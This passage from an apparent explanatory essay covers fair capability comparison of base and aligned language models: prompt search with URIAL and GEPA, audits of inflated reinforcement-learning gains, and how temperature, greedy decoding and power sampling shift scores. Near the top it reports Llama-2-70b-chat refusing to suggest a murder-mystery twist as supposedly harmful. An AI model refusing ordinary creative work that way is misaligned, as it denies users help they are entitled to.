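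Two of the paper's examples show how hard it is to tell a lost skill from a poor prompt. In the first, Llama-2-70b-chat refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, saying that murder mysteries can be harmful, while the base model with URIAL offered ten. Lin and colleagues blame RLHF for making the model oversensitive, but also note that the recommended system prompts may push models towards caution. The URIAL prompt contains similar warnings and the base model still answered, so the warnings can't be the whole cause, but they may affect a tuned model more. In the second example, Mistral-7b-Instruct wrote that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta. Lin and colleagues treat this as forgetting. An evaluator could have tested that by asking the tuned model again with the URIAL examples before the question.

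The same doubt applies to some larger losses that Lin and colleagues quote from Wang and colleagues (2023). Fine-tuning Llama-13b on one collection of instructions lowered its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, from 36.9 to 2.8. Many BBH problems are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed would score far more than 2.8. A score that low suggests the fine-tuned model was answering in a form the grading program did not accept, and it is a poor measure of how much reasoning ability the model had lost.

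The choice of measure also favoured URIAL. GPT-4 saw only the instruction and the answer, with no answer key, so a factual error lowered the score only if GPT-4 happened to notice it. Clarity, depth and engagement made up half of the average, and well-written examples demonstrate these qualities. People agreed with the automated ratings 87.8% of the time when they compared pairs of answers, so the ratings measure something that people value in a chat assistant. But mathematics and programming were only a small part of the test, and the open models, including those with URIAL, were clearly weaker than OpenAI's in those areas. Lin and colleagues write that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, programming and agents. URIAL is good evidence that a base model's default performance as an assistant badly understates what it can do, but not evidence about the size of the alignment tax on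 a test with right and wrong answers.

### Automated prompt search

Lin and colleagues wrote their prompt by hand. Software can now do this work, which makes it cheaper to put the same effort into both models. GEPA, the optimiser that Hu and Tang used in their experiments on selection bias, comes from Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*. It changes only the prompt and leaves the model's weights alone. The procedure is as follows:

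1. The evaluator supplies a simple prompt and some training questions, which GEPA splits into a feedback set and a selection set.
2. GEPA runs the prompt on a few feedback questions. It records the model's reasoning, the scores and any comments from the grading program, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads this record, looks for the reasons behind the failures and writes a revised prompt.
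4. GEPA tries the revised prompt on the same few questions. If the score improves, the prompt joins a pool of candidates, and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.
5. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool to revise next and repeats the process until the budget runs out. It returns the candidate with the best average score on the selection set.

To help keep the search from getting stuck, GEPA chooses the next prompt to revise from those with the top score on at least one question. It first removes any prompt if another does at least as well on every question and better on some. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more questions. This can preserve a prompt that does worse overall but solves a few questions that no other prompt solves, which would be discarded if GEPA always revised the prompt with the best average. GEPA can also merge two candidates.

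The resulting prompts can differ from the originals in much more than wording. One of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks required a model to answer questions by searching for documents twice. The original instruction for the second search was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version runs to about a page and includes advice on what to look for. For instance, if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question asks about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Such a prompt contains lessons from labelled questions, so an evaluator who uses GEPA should count those questions in the elicitation budget.

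*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) tests how much such a search can help a model that has had no training on the task. It compares GEPA with RLVR, which is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, was already post-trained, so the paper reports a gain from further training rather than a difference between a base model and an aligned one, but the two are calculated in the same way. The tasks were predicting what a piece of code will output (CodeIO) and judging whether a claim is true when checking it takes several steps (HoVer-hard).

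| Accuracy on held-out questions | Starting model, original prompt | Starting model, GEPA prompt | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CodeIO** | 22.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% |
| **HoVer-hard** | 2.6% | 10.1% | 19.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised scores by 18.6 points on CodeIO and 17.1 on HoVer-hard compared with the original prompt, and by 11.2 and 9.6 compared with the GEPA prompt. A better prompt, with no training, thus accounted for about two-fifths of the apparent gain on each task. The remaining gain is still large, so prompt search of this kind did not come close to replacing the training.

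Tiwari and colleagues also used GEPA to improve the prompt before training the model with it. The final scores were 41.5% and 19.3%, almost the same as after training with the original prompt. The researchers infer that reinforcement learning eventually teaches the model whatever the improved prompt had supplied. If so, some of the apparent new skill in studies of this kind is information that a one-page prompt could have supplied.

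A fair comparison also requires a search for the trained model. On HoVer-hard, running GEPA after reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.4% to 19.3%, less than half of the improvement from the search before training. The trained model starts at 16.4% here rather than 19.7% because the researchers scored this comparison differently. With a search for both models, training would raise the HoVer-hard score by roughly 9 points.

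These results seem to contradict the paper in which Agrawal and colleagues introduced GEPA and claimed that prompt evolution can outperform reinforcement learning. They found that GEPA beat GRPO, an RLVR method, by 6% on average across six tasks, also with Qwen3-8B, but they limited GRPO to 24,000 sampled attempts. Tiwari and colleagues compared CodeIO scores after about 280,000 attempts, with 256 at each of 1,100 training steps. The tasks and training methods also differ, so the budget may not be the whole explanation. Still, stopping training early makes prompting look better, and neglecting the prompt has the opposite effect.

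The experiments also show how closely a prompt can fit one version of a model. Tiwari and colleagues' method alternates between improving the prompt and training the weights. A model trained this way scored 21.2% on HoVer-hard with the prompt developed alongside it, but 17.9% with a prompt that GEPA had optimised for the starting model. An evaluator who tuned a prompt on the starting model and used it for both models would have understated the trained model's score by 3.3 points.

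GEPA may work poorly on a true base model. In a mathematics experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a Qwen3-8B base model that they had fine-tuned on mathematical solutions. Almost all of its improvement, from 20.0% to 47.2%, came from the trained weights rather than the prompt. They link this to the model's weaker ability to follow instructions. GEPA mostly writes instructions, so a base model that has never learned to follow them would probably benefit even less. Searching for good worked examples seems a better use of the budget for such a model.

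In the CodeIO experiments, gpt-5.2, a far stronger model than the one under test, proposed the changes to the prompt. If it adds its own knowledge of the task to the prompt, part of the higher score comes from that knowledge rather than the tested model's ability. A comparison can still be fair if the same model proposes changes for both tested models, but the best achievable score then depends on which proposing model the evaluator allows.

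### When examples lower a score

Searching for worked examples can also backfire. In *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing*, Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models could send users' questions to law, finance or healthcare, and reject questions that fit none of these. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on questions the model should accept and on those it should reject, so a model that rejects everything does badly.

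The researchers tried four kinds of prompt on seven models. The first was a standard instruction. The second came from DSPy, a program that builds prompts in a fixed format, and had no examples. The third added as many as six solved examples, which DSPy chose by trying several sets and keeping the one that scored best on held-out questions. The fourth was a GEPA prompt that started from the third. The study shows how differently two models can respond to the same procedure, though it does not compare base models with their aligned versions.

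| Score | Standard | DSPy, no examples | Searched examples | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | 81.79 | 77.99 | 90.87 | 82.94 |
| **Qwen3.5 2B** | 90.58 | 80.64 | 70.43 | 81.61 |
| **Granite 4 Tiny 7B** | 54.29 | 83.05 | 78.66 | 81.58 |

Without worked examples, Mistral 7B rejected too many legitimate questions. The examples showed it how to settle on a label, and its accuracy on questions it should accept rose from 69.5% to 87.9%. Qwen3.5 2B was already right about 90% of the time on both kinds of question. With the examples, its accuracy on questions it should reject fell from 91% to 56%, and on questions about machine learning, which fall outside all three fields, from 77% to under 2%.

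Šléher and colleagues attribute the fall to the examples, but about half of it occurred before any examples were added, when the score dropped from 90.58 to 80.64 in the DSPy format. The search used only 30 labelled questions, so it may also have picked a bad set of examples by chance. Each result comes from a single run.

With the standard prompt, Qwen3.5 2B beats Mistral 7B by 8.8 points, but with searched examples it loses by 20.4. When each model gets the best of its four prompts, their scores are 0.3 points apart. Both models went through the same procedure in each of the first two comparisons, so neither comparison is unequal in the usual sense. An evaluator who wants each model's best score has to include the standard prompt among the candidates and choose a prompt separately for each model, using questions set aside for that choice. GEPA, the more elaborate method, did not produce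 the best score for any of the seven models.

### Under-reported starting scores

Neglecting the prompt for the starting model has affected published claims. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu audited seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some reported large improvements from training with random rewards, from a single training example, or from rewarding a model for its own confidence. They compared each paper's score for the model before training with its developer's official figures or with standardised evaluations by other researchers. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below those figures. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did under a proper evaluation.

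As in Tiwari and colleagues' study, the reported result is a gain over the starting model, so under-eliciting that model makes the training look more effective. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the evaluators may have used the wrong prompt format, failed to recognise correct answers in the output, departed from the recommended sampling temperature or length limit, or left out the examples that help a model follow the format. They could only guess which of these causes applied to each paper, based on whatever settings it reported.

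The best-known case is *Spurious Rewards*, which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the model before this training. The auditors relied on a standardised evaluation from a paper on reproducing such results, where the same model scored 64.3%, about 15 points higher. The last column of the table subtracts that difference from each reported gain.

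| Reward used in training | Reported gain, in points | Lead over a starting score of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| **The model's own majority answer** | 26.5 | 11.2 |
| **Incorrect answers** | 24.6 | 9.3 |
| **Correct answer to one problem** | 24.4 | 9.1 |
| **Random** | 21.4 | 6.1 |
| **Answer format only** | 16.4 | 1.1 |

None of these trained models falls below the corrected starting score, but the gains are much smaller. In the last row, rewarding the model only for the format of its answers gained 16.4 points, while evaluating the untrained model properly gained about 15. We would expect similar gains if both mainly fixed the format, but the match could also be a coincidence, and the audit did not test this directly. *Spurious Rewards* reported that the odd rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and presented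 the results as drawing out abilities that certain models already had.

In an online discussion of the audit, one reader questioned the 64.3% because Qwen's developers had reported only 55.4% for the model, with four worked examples. The auditors answered that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset and so was not comparable with a score on MATH-500. Two other papers had reported 63.6% and 64.8% on MATH-500, so the starting score of 49% does look too low.

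The same reader's more serious objection was that a better test setup might add 15 points to every model, trained or not. The reported gains would then be correct even though all the scores behind them were too low. Checking this would require running the trained models through the better setup as well. The auditors agreed that this would be ideal but replied that, as far as they knew, the papers had not released the trained weights. Their audit had called for releasing the weights, along with the models' individual answers, which would let others see where the scoring went wrong.

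The original comparison understates the starting model's score by at least 15 points. The corrected comparison fixes that score but not the trained model's, so it is uneven in the opposite direction. For random rewards, if the better setup would raise the trained model's score by between zero and 15 points, the real gain is between 6.1 and 21.4 points. The published scores are not enough to narrow that range. A figure near the lower end seems more likely, because training gives a model a lot of practice with the test format. But that is an inference, and it is safer to conclude that the papers offer too little evidence for their claims than that the claims are false.

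Chandak and colleagues also concede that part of their comparison is not fully fair, because Qwen's official scores come from prompts with examples, while some of the trained models were tested without any. They argue that training which improves reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether the training was worth doing, but it doesn't measure how much the training changed what the model can do. Measuring that would require giving the examples to both the original and the trained models.

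### Testing many wordings

When both models are available, an evaluator can test directly whether a result depends on the prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, a study of game predictions, did this on a larger scale than most. When each model got its usual format, the base model won 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of 9.7 wins to each loss. The ratio was just over half that when both models got the same format, so the difference in format may have contributed something, but most of the base model's advantage remained.

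The researchers then tested 14 versions of the prompt, including the standard one, on the bargaining and negotiation games. Some reframed the task, for example by asking the model to predict what a human would do or by making it an outside observer. Others gave it a character, such as an expert, a selfish player or an emotional one. The rest changed the format or the order of the text. Ten versions produced enough usable data, and across these the base model won 959 of 1,003 comparisons. Its share of wins never fell below about 92%.

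The prompt version that asks the model to predict human behaviour is the most informative of the ten. An aligned model might do badly with the standard prompt because it answers as a sensible player should, rather than as real players did. Telling it to predict a human removes that problem, and an aligned model ought to be good at following that instruction. The base models still won by 105 to 3 with this version of the prompt.

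The standard prompt ends with the opening of a structured data record, so the only natural continuation is a decision such as "accept" or "reject". In two of the four versions that failed, the researchers replaced this ending with looser text, and the probability that base models assigned to any valid decision dropped from around 90% to below 10%. If the researchers had used only one of those wordings and counted invalid continuations as errors, they would probably have reported that base models were very bad at the task. Instead, they excluded any pair in which either model assigned less than 80% probability to valid decisions, which kept such failures out of the results.

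This design is a good check on whether one lucky phrase produced a result, and it takes little work once the prompts exist. It does not find either model's best score, because the wordings were the same for every model, none came from a search for the best prompt for a particular model, and the variations did not include worked examples. An aligned model given a few records of real games, including the players' choices, might still close some of the gap.

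## Temperature, sampling rules and length limits

The study of game predictions compared probabilities directly, without generating answers. Most capability tests need written answers, so the evaluator has to choose decoding settings, the rules for turning a model's probabilities into text. Post-training changes how a model spreads its probabilities, so settings that suit an aligned model can lower its base model's score by 20 points or more.

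### From probabilities to text

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This continues until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

The simplest rule picks each token at random in proportion to its probability. Temperature changes the probabilities before the pick. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ, its probability at temperature τ is:

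**pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)**

The sum in the denominator runs over all tokens and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are three possible tokens, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%.

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| **1** | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| **0.5** | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| **0.25** | 86.6% | 11.2% | 2.2% |
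| **Close to 0** | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so, in principle, gives the same answer on every run.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, p = 0.8 keeps A and B, at 62.5% and 37.5%. Temperature affects which tokens are kept. If the evaluator first lowers it to 0.25, A alone exceeds 80%, so only A remains and the result is greedy decoding.

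Lin and colleagues applied a repetition penalty only to their base models, to keep them from getting stuck in loops. The common version adjusts the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. If a token already appears in the text and its score is positive, the program divides that score by the penalty. With a penalty of 1.1, a score of 11 drops to 10, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of about 2.7. This can make answers worse in mathematics, where a correct solution has to repeat the same digits and symbols many times.

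Length limits matter because most grading programs look for a final answer at the end. If the model reaches the limit before giving one, the question counts as wrong however good the reasoning was.

### Post-training changes the spread

Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text by all sorts of writers, including careless ones, so the model spreads probability over many continuations. Post-training usually concentrates that probability on fewer. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning, using problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. Across 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, and the trained model produced 3.2.

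A lower temperature therefore helps a base model much more than an aligned one. In the example above, a temperature of 0.25 raises the base model's top token from 50% to 87%. An aligned model that already gives its top token 95% can gain at most 5 points. Small risks also add up over a long answer. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an error that ruins the solution, a 700-token answer avoids such errors about 50% of the time. Halving the risk raises this to about 70%.

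In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) published scores for a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and its aligned version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, under the same settings. They did not calculate an alignment tax, but their figures are enough to work one out. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

| Test and sampling rule | Base | Instruct | Alignment tax |
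|---|---|---|---|
| **MATH-500, baseline sampling** | 39.0 | 73.1 | −34.1 |
| **MATH-500, temperature 0.25** | 63.1 | 75.4 | −12.3 |
| **GPQA, baseline sampling** | 28.6 | 35.9 | −7.3 |
| **GPQA, temperature 0.25** | 31.4 | 35.1 | −3.7 |

On MATH-500, lowering the temperature raised the base model's score by 24.1 points and the aligned model's by 2.3, which removed almost two-thirds of the apparent gain from alignment. Both models had identical settings in each comparison, so an evaluator who used baseline sampling for both could truthfully claim equal treatment and still overstate the gain by more than 20 points.

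### How much published scores depend on settings

The largest study of these settings covers reasoning models, so the differences it examines are gains from further training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) begins by listing the settings behind published AIME scores. DeepSeek ran its R1-Distill models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and averaged 64 runs. LIMR's scores came from four runs at temperature 0.4 with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and Oat-Zero's came from a single run with greedy decoding and a limit of 3,000 tokens. Anyone comparing these scores was therefore also comparing the settings.

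Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied the sampling settings for nine post-trained models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, testing them on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems from an easier contest) and MATH-500. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points, and varying top-p over the same range changed it by up to 8 points.

Chance accounts for part of these changes. An AIME score typically varied by about 5 points from one run to the next, so an average of ten runs has a standard error of about 1.6. Even if temperature had no effect, the highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically be about 5 points apart. The 15-point change is well beyond that, but much of the 8-point change could be chance because it is the largest among nine models.

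Higher temperatures tended to give these post-trained models better peak scores, with more variation between runs. The Qwen2.5-7B base model scored better on MATH-500 at lower temperatures, so using a single temperature for base and post-trained models is hard to defend.

The variation between runs comes from the random seed, the number that starts the program's random choices. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with 20 seeds and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure can't be right for independent runs on a fixed set of 30 AIME questions. The standard deviation is largest when a model has an even chance on every question, and it is then √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 points. Their own final results have standard deviations of at most 9.0, so 15 may be the difference between the best and worst runs. Their advice to use at least ten runs on tests this small still holds,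 because each question is worth 3.3 points and a single run can easily be two questions off.

The computer cluster and the evaluation program can also affect scores, and these effects are easier to miss. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five clusters. Switching between two evaluation programs did not change one model's score but lowered S1.1-7B's from 22.2% to 17.7%.

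Lower length limits reduced scores too, especially on problems with long solutions. Answers that came close to the 32,768-token limit were almost always wrong. Longer answers were more often wrong even when the model finished them, so a generous limit removes only the errors caused by cutting off the text.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues next retested published models with settings tuned for each one and a suitable chat template. They used ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the larger tests. The token limit was 32,768, or 4,096 for models built on Qwen2.5-Math. Some results are below, with starting models in italics.

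| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***R1-Distill-1.5B*** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| **Open-RS1** | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| **FastCuRL** | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| **DeepScaleR** | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| ***Qwen2.5-Math-7B*** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| **Oat-Zero-7B** | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct** | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |

Most further reinforcement learning added little to R1-Distill-1.5B, which had already learned to reason from another model's solutions. The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the retest none of the three Open-RS models was significantly better than R1-Distill-1.5B. STILL-3 and Light-R1 showed no significant improvement either, and only DeepScaleR improved reliably across tests.

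FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 but only 4.7 on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting to the older test. The difference between those gains is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence of overfitting. Oat-Zero is a clearer case, gaining 7.3 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 on AIME 2025.

Gains over true base models held up much better. Oat-Zero improved on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64.3% on MATH-500 by 15.1 points, and two other reinforcement learning methods gained about 12 points. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored higher still. Chandak and colleagues compared the same 64.3% base score with the 49% in *Spurious Rewards*. Gains from supervised training on a stronger model's worked solutions also held up. OpenThinker raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025.

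The study's main recommendation is to tune temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keep them fixed across tasks. Like any search, this tuning needs validation questions that are separate from the test questions.

### Greedy decoding for everyone

Many evaluators avoid the problem by using greedy decoding for every model. It is repeatable, needs no tuning and appears to favour no model. A table in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* can be used to test whether greedy decoding is neutral. Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) were studying which problems to train on, and scored all their models twice on six mathematics tests. One score averaged four sampled answers per problem at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, and the other used one greedy answer. The trained models in the table learned from all 1,389 problems in a training set.

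| Average over six tests | Sampled | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B** | 19.9 | 22.8 |
| **The same model after RLVR** | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 53.6 | 38.7 |
| **The same model after RLVR** | 56.6 | 46.1 |

For every trained version of Qwen2.5-Math, average scores with sampling and with greedy decoding differed by at most 1.7 points. The untrained model scored 2.9 points higher with greedy decoding. R1-Distill scored far lower with greedy decoding. Jiang and colleagues put the difference at 12 to 18 points, although it was 10.5 for the version trained on all the problems.

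DeepSeek made R1-Distill-1.5B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so the table also compares a base model with its post-trained version. The gain from that fine-tuning is 33.7 points with sampling and 15.9 with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding therefore cut the measured gain by more than half, even though both models were decoded the same way. It increased the measured gain from the next stage of training, where RLVR improved R1-Distill by 3.0 points with sampling and 7.4 with greedy decoding, so we can't correct for greedy decoding by assuming that it always favours the earlier model.

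Jiang and colleagues attribute R1-Distill's lower scores under greedy decoding to endless repetition. Once a model has written the same passage a few times, another repeat becomes the most probable continuation, and greedy decoding has no randomness to break the loop. On the training problems, 22.5% of R1-Distill's greedy answers and 21.3% of Qwen2.5-Math's ended in a word-for-word loop, yet greedy decoding didn't lower Qwen2.5-Math's scores. Qwen2.5-Math may have looped mostly on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

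R1-Distill's lower score with greedy decoding may also come partly from a tighter length limit. The model could write up to 32,768 tokens when sampling but only 12,288 with greedy decoding, while Qwen2.5-Math was limited to 2,688 in both cases. The published scores don't separate the effect of the length limit from that of the decoding method.

The defence still fails even though the cause is uncertain, because greedy decoding, like other identical settings, can leave two models short of their best scores by very different amounts. It is worth trying on each model, and it seems to suit some base models well, but an evaluator who wants either model's best score has to try sampling too.

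### Power sampling

Changing the temperature adjusts the probabilities for one token at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to adjust the probability of whole answers. They wanted to test whether reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model, moving probability towards answers the base model already favours without adding new ones. If so, a better sampling method should get similar results from the base model without further training.

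Their target is the power distribution. If p(x) is the base model's probability of writing the whole answer x, the target probability is:

**p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α**

The sum runs over every possible answer x′. Karan and Du used α = 4, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Sampling from the power distribution resembles sampling at a temperature of 1/α, but it sharpens the probabilities of complete answers rather than of each next word. In an example adapted from the paper, an answer has two words, and the first is A with probability 0.4 or B with probability 0.6. Only one word can follow A, while three equally likely words can follow B, so each answer starting with B has a probability of 0.2. With α = 2, low temperature squares 0.4 and 0.6 to get 0.16 and 0.36, so B comes first 69% of the time. The power distribution gives the answer starting with A a weight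 of 0.16 and the three starting with B a combined weight of 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so A comes first 57% of the time. Greedy decoding would pick B and miss the most probable answer. The same thing could happen in a mathematics problem when a popular first step leads to confused reasoning and a less popular one leads to a clean solution.

Nobody can calculate the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du used a Markov chain, a process in which each new version depends only on the one before it. It works as follows:

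1. The base model adds a block of 192 tokens to the answer, at temperature 0.25.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program keeps the new version or returns to the old one, using the probability given below.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block. The process stops when the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

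The probability of keeping a new version x′ in place of x is:

**min(1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)])**

Here q(x′ | x) is the chance that the rewriting step turns x into x′. The q terms correct for this step producing some versions more often than others. The formula uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the sum that is impossible to compute cancels out. If the chain ran for long enough, its versions would follow the power distribution, but ten rewrites per block don't guarantee that.

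The method needs no training data or answer key, but it takes more computation than ordinary sampling. After k blocks of B tokens, each rewrite replaces half of the kB tokens on average. Over an answer of T tokens, with N rewrites per block, the method therefore generates about NT / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Answers in Karan and Du's experiments averaged 679 tokens, so the factor is about 10 × 679 / (4 × 192), or 8.84.

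They compared the results with models they had trained by GRPO on competition mathematics. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Accuracy | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500** | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval** | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA** | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
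| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500** | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval** | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B raises its score by 28.9 points if the base model uses ordinary sampling, 9.5 if it uses a low temperature and 3.7 if it uses power sampling. Lowering the temperature takes less compute than power sampling, and it alone accounts for two-thirds of the apparent gain. The base model's score with ordinary sampling, 49.6%, is very close to the one in *Spurious Rewards*, whose training code and settings Karan and Du used for the Qwen models. A poor choice of temperature could therefore explain why that paper's starting score was so low, although the prompt format could also explain it.

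GRPO lowered Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, so power sampling's 59.8-point lead over GRPO reflects an unsuccessful training run more than sampling's ability to replace training. The model had also gone through post-training before the experiment began.

Karan and Du applied power sampling only to the starting models, so it is unknown how much it would have improved the trained ones. The gain would probably be small for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because after GRPO its answers were already concentrated among those to which the original model assigned the highest probability, leaving little to sharpen. This concentration is also some of the better evidence that the training worked mainly by sharpening. It also makes the answers less varied, which matters when an evaluator counts several attempts at each problem.

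### Likely answers or the power distribution

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scalable Power Sampling* that the power distribution can be written one token at a time, by multiplying each token's low-temperature weight by a correction for how probable its best continuations are. In the two-word example, the correction is 1 for A and 1/3 for B, so the weights change from 0.16 and 0.36 to 0.16 and 0.12. Their method estimates the correction by writing several trial continuations for each promising token. They report that it matches or beats GRPO in several settings and takes less than a tenth as long as the Markov chain.

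Talwar and colleagues argue that none of these methods gets close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. Long continuations differ so much in probability that the most probable one dominates Ji and colleagues' estimate. Over 400 steps, the Markov chain increasingly accepted only rewrites that were more probable than the old version. A third method, Power-SMC, develops many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. In one run with 64 partial answers, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

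If these methods only pick likely answers, a simpler procedure should do as well. Talwar and colleagues had a model write 16 answers at once, kept the four most probable after every 64 tokens and replaced the rest with copies of those four. On MATH-500, this scored 70.0% with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, against 70.6% for Power-SMC, and the two tied at 76.9% with the aligned version. On GPQA, the simple procedure scored 1.5 to 3.2 points below Power-SMC, but Power-SMC barely improved on low-temperature sampling there. They did not test Karan and Du's original method here, so their argument against it is based on how the chain behaved.

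Fine-tuning models directly to match the power distribution gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its best scores of any method, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA, but for Phi it did worse than Power-SMC on MATH-500. The Qwen base model ended up giving answers that were far too short. Every added token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so short answers have an advantage, and raising the probabilities to a power increases that advantage. An exact version of power sampling might therefore be useless on some base models, and the approximate versions may work partly because they don't match the power distribution exactly.

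Under baseline sampling, the alignment tax on MATH-500 for the two Qwen2.5-7B models is −34.1, meaning that the aligned model scores higher. Applying either Power-SMC or the simple procedure to both models brings the tax to between −6 and −7, which reduces the aligned model's lead to about a fifth of its baseline size.

### Harder problems

Power sampling did much less to close the gap in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They ran the Markov chain on three base models and compared the results with versions trained by GRPO. On MATH-500, power sampling beat sampling at temperature 0.6 by 2.4 to 3.5 points, but the trained models still scored about 10 or 11 points higher. On AIME, where they tested two of the models, power sampling did not consistently improve on ordinary or greedy decoding. The trained models and a method that uses some of their tokens stayed about 5 to 14 points ahead.

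The results differ from Karan and Du's partly because the baseline temperature of 0.6 already captures some of the benefit of sharpening. The longer answers that AIME requires also caused problems. Power sampling raised the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

The settings may have lowered the scores of both the base and trained models. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block but allowed 8,192 tokens, which implies blocks of 512 tokens instead of 192. Karan and Du had warned that larger blocks need more rewrites, so the base models might do better with more of them. The length limit probably lowered the trained model's scores more than the base model's. The trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's AIME answers averaged 6,504 tokens, twice the base model's 3,248, and many must have reached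 the limit. The two errors push the measured gain in opposite directions, and their sizes are unknown.

The borrowing method shows more directly what the training changed. Both models receive the same text at every step. Where their most probable tokens differ, which happened at about 4% of positions, the program uses the trained model's token, and the base model writes everything else. Borrowing these tokens raised the 4-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost the trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised accuracy to 13.2%. When the program kept that opening but used the base model's top token at later disagreements, accuracy reached only 14.7%.

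Raising the probability of the base model's most likely tokens therefore recovers only part of the gain. The gain could still come from sharpening whole answers, which can favour a token other than the most likely one, as the power distribution favours A in the two-word example. The base model may already have given many of the borrowed tokens a fairly high probability, as Lin and colleagues found when they compared Llama-2 with its aligned version. But if the AIME gain comes from sharpening whole answers, the sampling methods that Zhang and colleagues tried did not reproduce it.

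## Letting one model reason before it answers

Zhang and colleagues' experiment with the opening word "Alright" suggests that the first few words of a response can determine whether a model works through a problem or states an answer immediately. Researchers call this written-out working a chain of thought. It helps because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model build on it in later steps, instead of having to fit the whole calculation into one.

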